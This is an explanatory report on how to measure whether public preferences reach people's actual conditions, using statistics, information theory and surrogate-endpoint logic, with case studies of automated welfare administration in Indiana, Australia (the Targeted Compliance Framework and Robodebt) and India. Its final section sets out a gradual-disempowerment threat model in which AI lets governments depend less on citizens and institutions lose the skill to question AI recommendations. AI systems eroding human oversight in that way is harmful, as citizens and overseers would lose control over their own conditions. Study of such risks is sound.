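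Here c is the correlation and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2.802 is the sum of 1.960 and 0.842. The 1.960 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent relationship to 5 percent, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a relationship that exists. For a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and the study needs about 29 cases. For a correlation of 0.1, z is 0.1003 and it needs about 783.

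A comparison of the 50 American states would therefore probably detect the link with decisions, but it would miss the link with conditions about nine times in ten. Following the states for 16 years would give 800 observations, but these would provide much less information than 800 separate cases, because a state's poverty rate is usually close to the previous year's. With figures like these, finding no relationship between preferences and conditions is weak evidence that people lack influence over conditions.

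Detecting a loss of influence is even harder. If the pass-through fell by 75 percent, the correlation between preferences and conditions would drop from 0.1 to about 0.025. A researcher would need about 2,800 cases from before the drop and another 2,800 from after it to have the same 80 percent chance of detecting it.

A weak correlation can still reflect an important effect. Rents, wages and illness may make poverty vary so much that public preferences account for only 1 percent of the variation, but that 1 percent could amount to thousands of people.

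### Information along the chain

Slopes and correlations describe straight-line relationships, but many decisions are yes or no. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, can handle both. Its unit is the *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *mutual information* between two variables is the average number of bits that knowing one provides about the other.

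Imagine a country in which half the towns want their street lights on all night and half want them off at midnight. If every council did what its town wanted, its decision would carry one full bit about the town's preference. Suppose instead that councils get it wrong 10 percent of the time, at random. The information that remains is:

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e × log₂ e − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

At an error rate of e, the errors cause H(e) bits of uncertainty. When e is 0.1, H(e) is 0.47, which leaves 0.53 of the original 1 bit. Errors in a tenth of cases remove almost half the information because an observer who sees a decision can't tell whether it is one of the errors.

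Suppose a contractor then sets the timers and does the reverse of what the council decided 30 percent of the time. A street is wrongly lit or unlit if exactly one of them, the council or the contractor, makes a mistake, so the overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. Only about 0.08 bits remain. The table shows the results for other contractor error rates, with the same councils.

| Contractor's error rate | Towns that get the lighting they want | Correlation with preferences | Information about preferences |
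|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.53 bits |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.32 bits |
| 30% | 66% | 0.32 | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 90% | 18% | −0.64 | 0.32 bits |

A measure taken on the councils' decisions would be 0.53 bits in every row. At an error rate of 50 percent, the street lighting carries no information about preferences, although half the towns still get the lighting they want. At 90 percent, it carries as much information as at 10 percent, because a contractor that nearly always does the opposite of what the council decided is as predictable as one that nearly always follows the decision. Mutual information shows only that conditions depend on preferences, so a researcher also has to check the sign of the correlation to see whether conditions move in the direction people want.

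Information can only shrink along a chain like this one. If preferences affect conditions only through decisions, and nothing else connects the two, then:

I(preferences; conditions) ≤ I(preferences; decisions)

I stands for mutual information, and this rule is called the *data-processing inequality*. If a council decision ignored residents, even a perfect contractor can't work out from it what they wanted. The rule limits only information, so the size of an effect, measured as a slope, can still grow along the chain, as when one dollar spent on vaccines saves families ten dollars in medical bills.

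The inequality does not apply when people can change conditions without going through the decision. They may use markets, as when residents who want light buy lamps for their own front doors. They may complain to the contractor, who then adjusts the timers in the streets where people object. They may also refuse to comply, like a resident who covers the lamp outside her bedroom window. If a council decided about its lights by tossing a coin, its decisions would carry no information about what residents wanted, but the actual lighting in the streets might still carry a good deal. A measure taken only on decisions would then understate people's influence.

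### Information without influence

The inequality can also fail without anyone having influence. If burglaries make residents want more light and also lead the police to put up their own floodlights, preferences and conditions will share information that never passed through the council. Janzing and colleagues reject mutual information as a general measure of causal strength because a common cause can produce it between two variables that have no effect on each other. Simoes (2024) gives the same warning about selection bias. For example, if journalists visit only towns with angry residents or dark streets, anger and darkness may seem related in their reports even if they are unrelated across the country.

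Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, propose measuring *information flow* instead. They compare the problem to tracking water in a river by adding a dye that the river doesn't normally contain. For public influence, information flow is how much information preferences and conditions would share if someone set the preferences at random, independently of whatever usually shapes them. Nobody can do that to a population, so a researcher has to calculate the flow from a causal model, and the accuracy of the result depends on the model.

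One of their examples shows why data alone may not be enough. Put in political terms, the public and business always want the same thing, and the government always does it. One government might follow only the public. Another might do what both groups want when they agree and toss a coin when they disagree. Since the groups have never disagreed, the two governments have identical records. But with the wishes of business held fixed, the flow of information from the public is 1 bit for the first government and about 0.31 bits for the second. Ordinary mutual information, after controlling for what business wants, is zero for both. Enns found a milder form of this difficulty in the American polling data, where the preferences of the rich and the poor overlap heavily.

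Janzing and colleagues think Ay and Polani's measure can also go wrong. Suppose a newspaper completely determines what the public wants and also lobbies ministers itself. Once a researcher holds the newspaper's position fixed, the public's preferences can't vary, so the flow from the public is zero even if ministers follow every poll. Janzing and colleagues instead treat each causal link as a wire that someone could cut. They feed the loose end with random values in the same proportions as before and calculate how much the pattern of results changes:

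strength of the link = sum of P × log₂(P ÷ P_cut)

The sum covers every combination of causes and effects. P is the probability of a combination with the wire intact, and P_cut is its probability after the cut. The paper's example is a vaccine that researchers hand out at random instead of letting patients choose, while keeping the number of doses the same. For the street lights, each council would receive a poll from a randomly chosen town instead of its own. If nothing else connects preferences and decisions, the strength of the link equals their mutual information, which was 0.53 bits.

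A strong link doesn't show where the variation passing along it came from. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the wire-cutting measure was never meant to divide up credit by source. If laws strongly affected conditions but the public hardly affected laws, the strength of the link from laws to conditions would mostly reflect the influence of whoever does shape the laws.

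We must also choose whether to measure actual or potential influence. If 98 percent of towns wanted their lights on and every council obeyed its town, mutual information would be only 0.14 bits, because preferences hardly vary. The *channel capacity*, which is the most information the link could carry under any mix of preferences, would still be one bit. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information because it reflects changes that happen often and is easier to estimate. For a study of influence, channel capacity seems more suitable, because we want to know what would happen if preferences changed. But we would have to estimate it from the few towns that want their lights off. The same problem arises with infant deaths, because nearly everyone wants fewer of them.

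### How finely to divide the outcome variable

A radio's tuning dial gives finer control over what the radio plays than its power switch does. Philosophers of science call this quality *causal specificity*, an idea that owes much to James Woodward. In 2015, Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed measuring it by the mutual information between a cause and its effect when someone sets the cause from outside. They wanted to find out whether genes are more specific causes than other mechanisms in a cell. *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (Weber, 2017) discusses their measure.

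The result depends on how finely a researcher divides the variables, even when residents have the same influence over their councils. Suppose cities are split equally among those whose residents want 0, 10, 20 and 30 more care visits, and every council orders exactly what its residents want. If a researcher records the number of additional visits ordered, the councils' decisions carry 2 bits of information about residents' preferences. If the researcher records only whether each council ordered an increase, the decisions carry 0.81 bits.

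This matters because studies like Gilens's record decisions as yes or no, while statistical offices often record conditions to a decimal place. Suppose the care service makes the ordered number of extra visits 90 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of the other three numbers at random. The visits then carry 1.37 bits of information about preferences, while the yes-or-no record of decisions carries 0.81 bits. Care would seem to follow the public more closely than the council's orders did, which is impossible in this chain. The researcher can avoid this error by recording decisions by the number of visits too.

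Finer divisions don't always help. Timing each visit to the second doesn't show how many visits residents wanted, and when there are few cases, using many categories will produce chance patterns that look like information. Philosophers have a related principle, *proportionality*, that a cause should be commensurate with its effect. But Gebharter (2023) notes in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* that the principle has been hard to state precisely and that some philosophers doubt it is useful. A reasonable rule for measuring influence is to divide decisions and conditions into the same steps, each large enough for people to care about the difference.

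### Laws as a substitute for conditions

Medical researchers face a similar choice. A trial that waits to see which patients die may take many years, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint* that they can measure sooner, such as tumour size or blood pressure. Political scientists who study laws to learn about influence over people's lives use laws in much the same way. The shift in preferences corresponds to the treatment, the law to the surrogate endpoint, and people's actual conditions to the outcome the researchers want to know about.

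Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. In practice, this mainly requires that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the true endpoint. For laws and conditions:

P(condition, given the law and preferences) = P(condition, given the law)

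P stands for probability. The surrogate must also help predict the true endpoint, so a purely symbolic law would not qualify.

The equation fails if a treatment affects patients other than through the surrogate. A cancer drug, for example, might shrink tumours but also be toxic enough to kill some patients. Public preferences likewise affect conditions without going through policy, by way of markets, complaints and non-compliance. The equation also fails if inspectors enforce a law more strictly where the public cares about it, because two towns with the same law will then have different conditions.

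Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard it can be to define a surrogate well. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to meet two conflicting requirements. It had to be broad enough that the cancers it left out carried very little risk of death, and strict enough that women with such a diagnosis were equally likely to die whether or not they were in the screening programme. A measure of enacted policy has a similar problem. It has to include budgets, staffing and penalties if they affect people's lives, and laws it scores as equal must work equally well whether or not the public wanted them.

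Whether a surrogate is valid also depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the text of a benefit law might be a good guide to jobseekers' incomes in two years when the same officials handled claims. It could be a poor guide if the agency changed how it handled claims in between, even if the text stayed the same.

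### More of a helpful law, but worse conditions

So far, using laws in place of conditions has mostly misstated the size of people's influence, but it can also get the direction wrong. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed that a treatment can worsen the true endpoint even when the treatment improves a surrogate and the surrogate improves the true endpoint. They called this the *surrogate paradox* and found that it can occur even when the surrogate meets several accepted definitions.

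In an invented political example, a law requires landlords to insulate the homes they rent out. Sixty towns have plenty of builders, and the law gives each of them 100 more warm homes. The other 40 towns have too few builders, so many landlords there leave homes half-finished over the winter, and each town ends up with 50 fewer warm homes. Across all 100 towns, the law would add an average of 40 warm homes per town. Then public concern about cold homes grows, and more towns pass the law.

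| Kind of town | Effect of the law in each town | Towns with the law before the shift | Towns with the law after the shift | Change in warm homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough builders (60 towns) | +100 | 45 | 50 | +500 |
| Too few builders (40 towns) | −50 | 5 | 30 | −1,250 |
| All 100 towns | +40 on average | 50 | 80 | −750 |

The public wanted warmer homes and got 30 more laws of a kind that helps on average, but 750 fewer homes are warm. Most of the towns where the law works had already passed it, so the shift in opinion mainly spread it to towns where it does harm. This result doesn't require preferences to affect conditions directly. People did influence how warm the homes were, but in the opposite direction to the one they wanted.

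*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three requirements that, when all are met, rule out the paradox. In this example, the first is that towns with the law have better conditions than towns without it. The second is that the shift in preferences doesn't make the law rarer. The third is that, among towns with the same law, conditions are no worse after the shift. The third requirement fails because the average gain in towns with the law falls from 85 warm homes to about 44.

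VanderWeele (2013) warns in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that a strong correlation between laws and conditions is not enough to rule out the surrogate paradox. Statisticians have since looked for safeguards that researchers can check, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers some that involve only observed data. But to check whether laws predict warmer homes, someone must still have measured home temperatures in at least some towns.

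Even a correct average can hide harm to some people. If all 15 remaining towns with enough builders had passed the insulation law, instead of five, the total would have risen by 250 warm homes, but the 25 towns without enough builders would still have lost 1,250. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work on an individual version of the paradox. That work puts bounds on the share of people for whom a good result on the surrogate could hide a bad one on the true endpoint.

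The paradox is probably much less common in politics than a simple loss of pass-through, because it requires the shift in opinion to make conditions worse overall, through the law or by another route, rather than just fail to improve them. But a researcher who only counted laws could not distinguish between the paradox, a loss of pass-through, and success.

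## What has automated administration done to the link between law and result?

*Automated administration* is the use of software to apply the law to individual cases with little or no human judgement. It can raise pass-through by replacing officials who might pocket part of a school grant, but it can also repeat the same mistake in every case. Researchers and official inquiries have studied both effects closely in the United States, Australia and India.

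The best-known cases over-represent failures that somebody caught. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, report that by 2016 every US state let people apply for food assistance online, through a call centre or in a telephone interview, up from ten states in 2002. Most of these changes never led to a lawsuit or an inquiry. The systems in the best-known cases also mostly followed fixed rules, and AI agents could fail differently. None of the studies compared results with what the public wanted, so they are evidence about pass-through, not about whether lawmakers listened to the public.

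### Indiana: similar rules, fewer people on benefits

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced a plan to modernize the state's welfare system, which he blamed for fraud, errors and poor service. The state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications and renewals for food assistance (SNAP), cash welfare for poor families with children (TANF), and Medicaid, which pays medical costs for people with low incomes. The state kept control of policy and made the final decisions on eligibility.

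Under the old system, a local caseworker guided each family through the process. Under the new one, people applied online or by phone, and spoke to a different operator each time they called. A computer put each task in a queue for whoever was free. One missing document could lead to a refusal, and the notices did not explain what was wrong. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 by early 2009. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman lost her benefits because she missed an interview while she was in hospital with terminal cancer.

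Software was only part of the problem, because the state had also outsourced the work and the call centres had too few trained staff for the number of calls. Wu and Meyer's results therefore measure the effect of the whole change, and a better-run automated system might have done much less harm.

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system was working badly, which left 33 of the 92 counties with the old arrangements. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in the two groups of counties before and after the change, a method called *difference-in-differences*. They left out the two most populous counties because they were too unlike the rest.

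The comparison matters because the Great Recession was pushing more people onto benefits everywhere. Suppose enrolment rises by 20 percent in counties with the old system and by 5 percent in counties with the new one. A simple count would show growth in both, but enrolment in the automated counties is about 12 percent lower than if it had kept pace. The method assumes that, without automation, enrolment would have followed the same path in both groups. That is plausible because food assistance enrolment had moved almost in parallel for the previous 18 years.

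Enrolment fell in all three programmes, but by very different amounts:

| Programme | How often recipients had to renew | Fall after one year | Average fall over three years | Gap four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash welfare | Every 6 months | 24% | 19% | None |
| Food assistance | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 10% | 3%, which could be chance |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 3% | 2% |

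The system removed a larger share of people from programmes that required more frequent renewal. The reason could instead be that families on cash welfare are poorer and cope less well with paperwork, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who received benefits from all three programmes before the change. These people were much more likely to lose cash welfare than Medicaid, so most of the difference must come from the programmes' procedures.

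The system also changed who received help. People who joined food assistance in the automated counties had past incomes 8.9 percent lower than comparable people elsewhere, which suggests that those who gave up on applying were often better off. But people who left the programme in those counties also had incomes 7.9 percent lower, and were more likely to be disabled. Renewal was therefore removing people who needed the help most. Across everyone still enrolled, the two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving average incomes 2.8 percent lower. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the new system directed help slightly better than the old one.

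Indiana ended IBM's contract in December 2009 and brought back more contact with local caseworkers. The gap in cash welfare later disappeared, probably because the programme has strict time limits and most of the families it had served in 2008 would have left by then anyway. Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower four years after the system ended. This result is the least certain, because Indiana introduced IBM's system to whole groups of neighbouring counties at once, and when Wu and Meyer allow for events that affected a whole group, the fall in enrolment could be due to chance.

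A measure based on eligibility law would have missed all this, because the same rules applied in every county. It might even have recorded an improvement, because Indiana opened Medicaid to low-income single adults in 2008. Meanwhile, the automated counties were enrolling fewer people than they otherwise would have.

Enrolment figures could have shown the problem quickly for some programmes. In the first 12 counties, the share of people on food assistance fell by 10 percent within six months, before the system reached the last 20 counties. The problem was harder to see in Medicaid, where enrolment in the automated counties never dropped sharply but grew more slowly than elsewhere. Processing times would have been misleading, because they could improve when people lost benefits. Call centre workers were so far behind that they sometimes recommended refusing an application just to make their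 times look better.

Enrolment measures how a policy was carried out. Enrolment records cannot show whether a family that lost food assistance went hungry, borrowed money or turned to relatives.

This case also can't show whether people lost influence. In the earlier equation, a condition equals c + d × policy, plus other causes. IBM's system may have lowered c, so that fewer people received benefits under any given law, or it may have lowered d, so that a change in the law had less effect. Suppose legislators later made 1,000 more families eligible for food assistance, and 700 of them would have enrolled under the old system. If only c had fallen, 700 would still enrol, but if d had fallen too, perhaps only 600 would. People lose influence over the result only if d falls, and a researcher can't tell whether it has fallen unless the law changes.

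### The Targeted Compliance Framework: a new law, the same results

In Australia, the software stayed the same after the law changed. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to complete other tasks required for their benefits. The government pays private companies to help people find work, and these companies record the failures as demerits. A jobseeker with enough demerits enters a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment, and the second costs two weeks' payment. After the third, the government cancels the payment, and the person has to reapply and wait at least four weeks.

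Until 2022, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had to decide only whether a recipient had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If there was no such excuse, the law required the government to cancel the payment. The official recorded the failure on a computer, which cancelled the payment automatically.

In April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may". Officials now had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But the software went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure. In the reverse of policy drift, the law had changed while the software stayed the same, so software that was lawful in March became unlawful in April.

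*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, found that 964 people had lost their payments in this way by July 2024. Most jobseekers on these payments receive between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight. The report cites an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult, so few are likely to have enough savings to cover four weeks without a payment.

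#### Why nobody noticed

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the scheme, had asked for the amendment. Its policy staff thought the new wording would give better legal support to what officials already did, so they planned no changes to the process. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the computer worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR told the agency that it expected no change in procedures, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further questions.

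Both agencies had quality checks, but the checks could not find this kind of error. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's *business rules*, the instructions that programmers turn into code. Nobody had updated these rules to match the law, so software could pass the test and still not comply with the law. Services Australia checked for decisions that the law did not support, but it believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so its checkers had no reason to flag them.

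The error came to light by accident in September 2023, while outside lawyers were advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. At their average rate, about 350 cancellations would have taken place during those months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had left jobseekers to bear a risk it could have borne itself.

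The pause did not protect everyone it was meant to. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after 4 July, under a separate power that the department did not pause until September. In February 2025, Services Australia was still writing to warn jobseekers that one more failure could lead to cancellation.

#### What the law should have changed

The later compensation process gives a rough idea of how much difference the amendment should have made. DEWR reviewed all 964 cases to compensate people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the new discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* report (2025). By the department's own assessment, the amendment should have saved about two-thirds of these people from cancellation, but it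 saved none, so the pass-through was zero.

The true share could be higher. The second report found the process unfair because people whose claims DEWR rejected had to produce information about events up to three years earlier, even though the government had made the error. The department that had broken the law also judged the share itself, in hindsight.

What Parliament wanted is somewhat unclear. The official explanation of the bill said that officials could decide not to cancel a payment when cancellation was "not the appropriate response", but it also reflected DEWR's view that procedures would stay the same. A researcher who read only the law would record a move towards leniency in April 2022, while one who relied on the passage about procedures might record no change. Courts apply the text, so the cancellations were unlawful either way, but it is less certain that they prevented something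 voters or legislators had asked for.

A broad measure of conditions would also have missed the failure. By December 2025, the government had repaid 604 people an average of about $1,445 each. If each of the 985 cancellations (some people lost their payments more than once) cost about that much, the total loss was roughly $1.4 million. Averaged over a caseload of about 700,000 jobseekers, that is about $2 each over more than two years, too little for any survey of incomes to detect.

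A narrower measure would have revealed the error, namely the share of people failing a third time without a reasonable excuse who then lost their payments. Before April 2022 the law required all of them to lose their payments. Afterwards, some should have kept them. If an official applying the law correctly would have cancelled only one payment in three, the chance that the first ten cases would all end in cancellation is about 1 in 59,000, assuming the cases are independent. There were about 36 cancellations a month, so the agencies had enough cases to detect the error within weeks of the amendment.

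#### Lawful decisions that were also wrong

Checking the system against the law would still have missed other problems. When someone in the penalty zone appears to miss a requirement, the system suspends their payment before an official has looked into the reason. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 of these apparent failures and rejected 27 percent of them after talking to the jobseeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. In about a fifth of the rejected cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying, and in another fifth, the person had been confused about what they had to do.

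Officials therefore threw out about 4,900 failures, compared with 985 unlawful cancellations. A suspension is usually shorter than a cancellation, and people could get the money back. But the scheme's stated purpose was to penalize only those who persistently failed without a good reason. An investigator who compared the software with the rules on suspension might have found nothing wrong, even though the suspensions often affected people the scheme was not supposed to punish.

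The harm also fell disproportionately on First Nations people, who made up 16 percent of those using the employment service but 46 percent of those whose payments the government had unlawfully cancelled. The same software applied to everyone, so the difference must have arisen largely in earlier steps, for example in who received demerits and who managed to explain their circumstances. According to the second report, officials often had little background information about jobseekers, and the result of an interview depended heavily on how well jobseekers could speak up for themselves.

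The 964 cases may also be a small part of the total. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes concerns about a different cancellation power, which applies to people who do not re-engage with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The Ombudsman cites an article in *The Guardian* that put the number of illegal cancellations above 300,000.

#### The position in late 2026

The department accepted the second report's recommendations that applied to it (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). In August 2026 its secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations under the amended provision would stay on hold until there were safeguards to ensure that officials used their discretion. He expected this in the first quarter of 2027. According to DEWR, two other parts of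 the scheme resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for people who do not re-engage within four weeks. That month the department also began inviting people to claim compensation.

The discretion that Parliament created in April 2022 will have had no lawful effect on cancellations for almost five years. Since July 2024, the government has cancelled nobody's payment under this provision, which is more lenient than the law requires. A study of results would show cancellations falling to zero in mid-2024 and might attribute the fall to a change in public opinion or in the law, but cancellations stopped because officials had found a fault.

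The same act required the department's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on fairness, privacy and transparency in the use of technology. The secretary delayed the framework after the Robodebt inquiry so that the rules would fit with wider government plans. In September 2026 the department was still consulting the public on a draft. A measure of enacted policy would count jobseekers as having gained these protections in 2022.

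### Robodebt: results contrary to the law

Australia's Parliament never changed the law to permit Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services proposed the scheme, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015.

The scheme relied on *income averaging*. The law set a person's benefit according to their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the whole year. The software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

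For example, suppose a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She is out of work for the second half and correctly receives $500 a fortnight. The software averages her annual income of $20,800 to $800 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $150. It therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by $350 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her $4,550, although she owes nothing.

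Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income is the same all year. But people usually claim unemployment benefits because their income has changed, so the method was least reliable for those it was most often applied to. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the report of a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. It also concluded that removing people from the process had been a key factor in the harm.

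The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who received a demand but never paid. The government that issued the statement had opposed the scheme before taking office.

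Researchers who studied the laws would have found no change, because the income test stayed the same. Those who studied budgets would have found a decision to recover overpayments, which many voters presumably supported. Those who measured output would have seen the government send many more debt notices and collect more money, and might have concluded that it was keeping its promise. An output measure would have been worse than no measure, because it rose with the number of false debts.

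A measure of conditions could have shown that some people on low incomes had lost money. That would not have shown whether their debts were real either, since people who repay a real debt also have less money afterwards. Anyone with access to the records could have found out in the first year by checking each debt in a sample against the person's payslips.

The government had warnings about the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice about its legality. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. That same year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to a $1.2 billion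 settlement.

Indiana halted its expansion after 15 months, and the unlawful cancellations in the Targeted Compliance Framework lasted 27 months. Robodebt lasted about four years, though it was the most widely criticized of the three while it was running. In Indiana the failing system gave officials more work and made the state look incompetent. Robodebt brought in money, so the government had a reason to doubt its critics. A measure that detects decoupling early is of limited use to people who cannot make the government act on it.

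### India: closer to the law, with some people left out

Software can also make results follow the law more closely. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, for pensions and a national programme that entitles rural households to paid work. Under the old system, officials could claim wages for work nobody had done, or hand over less than people had earned, and keep the money. Economists call money lost this way *leakage*.

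The state government began to pay people through cards linked to their fingerprints and agreed to introduce the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people, so differences that appeared later were very likely due to the cards. The researchers also planned the comparison before anyone knew whether the cards would work, which makes the result more trustworthy than one from a scheme that drew attention because it failed.

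After about two years, only around half of payments in the areas with the new system used it. Even so, workers there received their wages sooner, and household earnings from the work programme were about a quarter higher than elsewhere. The government was not clearly spending more, and most of the extra money came from a fall in leakage of well over a third. The researchers found no sign that the cards made it harder for people to get work or pensions.

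The law and the budget would not have shown this improvement. Central spending would not have shown it either, because the government was paying out about the same amount as before. Central spending also failed to show the theft of school grants in Uganda. The researchers found the gain only by asking households what they had received. If the state later raised wages in the programme, more of the increase would probably reach workers, so the cards may have increased voters' influence over rural incomes as well as the incomes themselves.

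*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by the same economists, reports a less favourable result from the state of Jharkhand. The government there required people to prove their identity with a fingerprint each time they collected subsidized food from a ration shop. This experiment was also randomized and covered about 15 million people.

The fingerprint check did not reduce leakage by itself. A shopkeeper can confirm a customer's identity and still give them less grain than the law entitles them to. The check also caused a 10 percent fall in the value of food received by households that had not linked their ration card to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, even though they were still entitled to that food.

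Jharkhand then began using the electronic records to work out how much grain each shop should have left over from earlier months, and sent the shop that much less. Leakage fell sharply, but households received less food, which suggests that shopkeepers passed part of the cut to their customers. This second change was not randomized, so the evidence for its effects is weaker than for the fingerprint check.

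The two states differed in how they treated people the technology could not identify. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people without a fingerprint where necessary, which left some room for fraud but protected those who had no card. Jharkhand was stricter and was also trying to save money. Its total spending and leakage figures would have made the later change look like a success. The average amount of food received would have shown some of the harm, but the fingerprint check had little effect on that average because most households had already linked their cards. To find the families who lost food, the researchers had to look separately at households that had not linked their cards.

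## Could AI administration leave decisions responsive while conditions drift?

The governments that used the automated systems in Indiana, Australia and India all still needed their citizens' labour, taxes and votes. If AI reduced that need, a possibility Kulveit and colleagues consider, software could keep making the same kinds of mistakes, but governments would have less reason to correct them.

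### Why a government might need its people less

Voting is the most obvious way for citizens to influence a state, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on its people may matter more. Governments need workers to run the economy and the administration, taxpayers to provide revenue, and soldiers and police to keep order. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom they cite, argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. For example, a state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, who may refuse an order or join a coup.

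AI could weaken each kind of dependence. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could raise most of their revenue by taxing the profits. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers. The lower cost would tempt governments, which might also fear falling behind rival states if they held back. Governments could still share the new wealth with their citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for payments, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

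The argument combines a claim about the past with several about the future:

| Claim | What supports it now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Governments have served people partly because they needed them | The history of taxes, armies and schools; the contrast with states that live on oil | Some evidence, open to dispute |
| AI will greatly reduce that need | AI already helps to process benefit claims, but governments still rely on people | Forecast |
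| Governments that need people less will serve them less | An analogy with oil states | Forecast |
| Elections and lawmaking will continue while results stop following them | Single programmes in which a change in the law had no effect | Forecast for whole states |

Oil states, or *rentier states*, can do without most taxes and can pay important groups, such as the army, to stay loyal. Kulveit and colleagues see them as an example of governments becoming less dependent on their citizens. But many of the best-known examples were not democracies when the oil money arrived. Norway was, and it has remained one, which suggests that established elections can survive a large income from oil. Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, courts and army, though, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a government hardly needed people.

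Dependence doesn't guarantee influence either. Plantation owners in the American South relied completely on the labour of enslaved people, who had no say in the law. People gain influence when they can withhold something a government needs. Retired people can withhold mainly their votes, and politicians are often very reluctant to cut pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, many of whom have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody has yet seen a democracy in which almost everyone is in a pensioner's position.

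### Why laws might still follow opinion

A government that needed people less might ignore them when it passed laws. B would then fall, and a study of enacted policy would detect the change. Decisions would stay responsive while conditions drifted only if politicians had a reason to keep passing popular laws without making sure the laws worked.

Politicians will usually win more votes by announcing a new law than by auditing how software applies an old one. A parliament can pass a bill in weeks, and ministers can take credit for it the same day. Controlling how software applies the law requires engineers, lawyers, access to a vendor's code and data, and years of checking, and few voters will ever know whether anyone did the work. The same incentive already leads governments to adopt policies faster than they hire people to carry them out.

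*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that visible crises will draw staff and money away from slow problems until institutions no longer have the skill to question what AI systems recommend, even though people still vote and legislatures still pass budgets. In the paper's simulations, institutions reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing any government, so they are weak evidence of whether or when this will happen.

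### Who makes the final decision now

Governments already use AI or similar software to help decide what individuals receive. The law often still requires a human to make the final decision, but that person's power to change the result varies widely.

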